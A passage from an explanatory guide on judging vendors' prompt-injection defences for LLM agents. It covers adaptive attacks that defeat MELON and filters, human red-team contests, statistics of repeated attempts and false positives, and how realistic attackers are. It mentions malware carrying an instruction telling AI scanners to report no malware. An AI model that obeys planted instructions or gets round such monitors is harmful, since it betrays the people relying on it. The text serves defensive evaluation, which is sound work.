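Marking and repetition left the agent useful but barely protected it. PIGuard protected it best, but the agent then completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence.

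A fixed test can also give a defence credit for the model's own resistance. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded 75 per cent of the time. A vendor who added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini could truthfully report that no fixed attack had succeeded. A reviewer should therefore also ask for results with the defence switched off.

Tests of MELON show how much an attacker's knowledge of a defence matters. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. An attacker who knew nothing about the design succeeded 76 per cent of the time against an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker who knew the design wrote injections that took effect only in the normal run, and succeeded 95 per cent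 of the time.

Human attackers found weaknesses that the program missed. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the program and the contestants attempted, the program succeeded in 69 per cent and at least one contestant succeeded in every one. The comparison favours the humans because many people could try each scenario. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in only 75 per cent. Still, a vendor who tested only with a program would have missed some working attacks.

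The study left out designs like CaMeL, which plan an agent's steps before it reads untrusted text, because most of the benchmark's attacks were bound to fail against them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) noted that the published results for defences outside the model still came from fixed benchmarks. The argument for such designs is strong, but a vendor should also test them with attacks adapted to the defence, on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

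A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove much if the attack itself was broken. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, tested an attack program that improves its injections by comparing their scores. Against most combinations of model and defence, every score was zero, so the program couldn't tell which injections were better. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. A tester can guard against the problem by first checking that the attack works on an unprotected model.

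Scoring can also count failed attacks as successes. One of Nasr and colleagues' attack programs learned to get high scores by repeating a string many times, without defeating the defence. The researchers checked every reported success by hand, and a reviewer should ask whether a vendor did the same.

### A 1 per cent chance, tried 100 times

If an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

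1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

"At least one success" can be a misleading measure when there are many attempts. CAISI helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. With an average of more than 19,000 attempts per model, a model that failed once in 5,000 independent attempts would have a 98 per cent chance of failing at least once.

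Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the chances of the next. In practice, attempts often aren't independent. If one attack in 100 always works and the others never do, an attacker who tries each once is certain to succeed, but one who picks a single attack at random and repeats it has a 1 per cent chance.

CAISI repeated five attack tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one success in 25 would have been almost certain for each task, so repetition evidently helped little on some tasks. An adaptive attacker may succeed more often than independent attempts would, because each failure may improve the next attempt.

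If a provider bans an account after ten failed attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63 to about 10 per cent, but using ten accounts raises it back to 63. A limit of ten attempts a day leaves the chance at 63 per cent but spreads the attempts over ten days, which gives staff more time to notice them.

A provider will usually detect only some of the failures. Suppose it notices 5 per cent of them and bans the account each time. The chance of success before a ban is then

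0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17.

With six accounts it is about 67 per cent, so the ban is only as effective as the checks on new accounts. The ban does even less against someone who plants an injection in an email or web page, because that attacker may have no account to ban.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of monitoring on an image classifier. One attack, which sends many similar images, eventually succeeded in all 100 trials. When a monitor compared each query with the last 50, the attack succeeded in only 13 trials before the monitor caught it. The attacker could almost always get past the monitor by sending more than 35 rounds of harmless images between attack rounds, but this took far more queries. A program like TextFooler, which can send over a thousand versions of one review, would probably be just as conspicuous, but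 an attacker who builds the altered text on another model and sends only the finished version would not stand out.

### No successes in 300 trials

The vendor's 300 blocked injections don't show that the true success rate is zero. To find the highest rate *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, a reviewer can solve

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.01, or 1 per cent. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. The email assistant could therefore still fail once in 100 attempts, and someone with 100 independent attempts would then have a 63 per cent chance of getting through. To show that such an attacker has less than a 1 per cent chance, the vendor would need about 30,000 trials without a success.

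The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 injections were really ten ideas with 30 small variations each, they might provide little more evidence than ten trials, and the true rate could be as high as 26 per cent. The limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. For example, a test with only English injections, however many, can't show how the assistant handles Persian ones.

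*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models with nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the same rule, its true leak rate against that attacker is at most about 0.02 per cent, though the trials were not fully independent because each attack built on earlier ones. The result is encouraging for secrets that a program can search for, but less informative about harmful advice or false summaries, which have no fixed wording.

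### A good filter and ten million requests

Suppose a filter detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. It screens 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 99 | 1 |
| Legitimate requests | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 |

Only about one blocked request in 100 is an attack. Checking each one for two minutes would take a member of staff 337 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.001 per cent for half of the blocked requests to be attacks. Constitutional Classifiers++ reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, which would still mean about 5,000 refusals here.

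A reviewer should ignore claims about overall accuracy, because a filter that blocked nothing would classify 99.999 per cent of these requests correctly. Measuring the false positive rate also requires a large sample, for the same reason as measuring the attack success rate. If a vendor tests 1,000 legitimate messages and the filter blocks none, the true rate could still be 0.3 per cent, which would mean 30,000 wrongly blocked requests in 10 million.

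Whether 10,000 false positives are acceptable depends on what happens to them. Sending those requests to a slightly weaker model is a minor nuisance, but suspending 10,000 customers could do more damage than the attacks.

### Are the attackers in these tests realistic?

Eykholt and colleagues think researchers assume too strong an attacker. Papers often give the attacker direct and unlimited access to a model, and ignore the logins, rate limits, alerts and staff that protect it. A new defence then has to be almost perfect on its own, while a new attack only has to work in a laboratory. Among the relevant papers at two leading security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 on attacks and four on defences.

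Evidence suggests that real attackers use simpler methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They also studied phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain in July 2022. The tricks they identified included blurring, cropping and misspelling, which criminals had used for decades. Their other example is Facebook's spam defence, whose first layers stop mass attempts before they reach the more elaborate models. A spammer has to pass every layer and doesn't get an immediate result to learn from.

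*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real cases, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. It argues that in some it is unclear who would want to carry out the attack, and that in others ordinary precautions could have reduced the risk. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on image classifiers worked less well against real cloud APIs than research papers had suggested.

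Two large studies of real-world prompt injections found that most were crude. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés and found hidden text meant to influence the screening in about 1 per cent. In over 90 per cent of these, the hidden text only added material such as lists of skills and gave the model no instructions. None used the computer-optimised strings common in research. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found about 15,300 injections on the web, 95 per cent of which followed just 54 templates. In the paper's tests, models obeyed the injections at most 8 per cent of the time.

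However, the way these researchers looked for attacks made crude ones easier to find. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed an injection with original wording. Apruzzese and colleagues studied pages that the detector classified with low confidence, which leaves out any page it confidently misclassified. Job applicants are also unusual attackers, because they seldom learn why a résumé failed and can't easily try again.

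Attackers may also be using crude methods only because those still work. When crude methods fail against a system worth attacking, people adapt. Storm-2139's tool helped users reword descriptions that Microsoft's filter had rejected, and one distiller tried more than 12,000 techniques against Claude. IT Brew reports that criminals have begun writing text aimed at AI security tools, including malware that contains an instruction to report that no malware was found.

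Adapting an attack is also becoming easier, because a model can do much of the work. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating agents attack Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios. When the agents ran on older Gemini models, they found almost no successful injections within 150 queries. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within 320. Google's defences outside the model were off and the injected actions were harmless, so the results don't show how often real crimes would succeed. But the target model was the same throughout, and it was less secure against a stronger attacker. A vendor therefore has to repeat its adaptive tests when stronger models come out, even if its own product hasn't changed.

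The reviewer should assume a stronger attacker when a successful attack would be worth more. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because such attackers are more common. That defence may be enough for a site that sorts film reviews. If the system is an agent that can read a company's files and send email, the reviewer should assume that someone will study the defence.

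The reviewer should also ask how much time and skill the attack took, not just how many queries. In a 2021 phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal who can send queries for almost nothing would probably prefer the third-place team's approach, and a limit based on the winner's figure would be a poor guide to how soon the attack might come.
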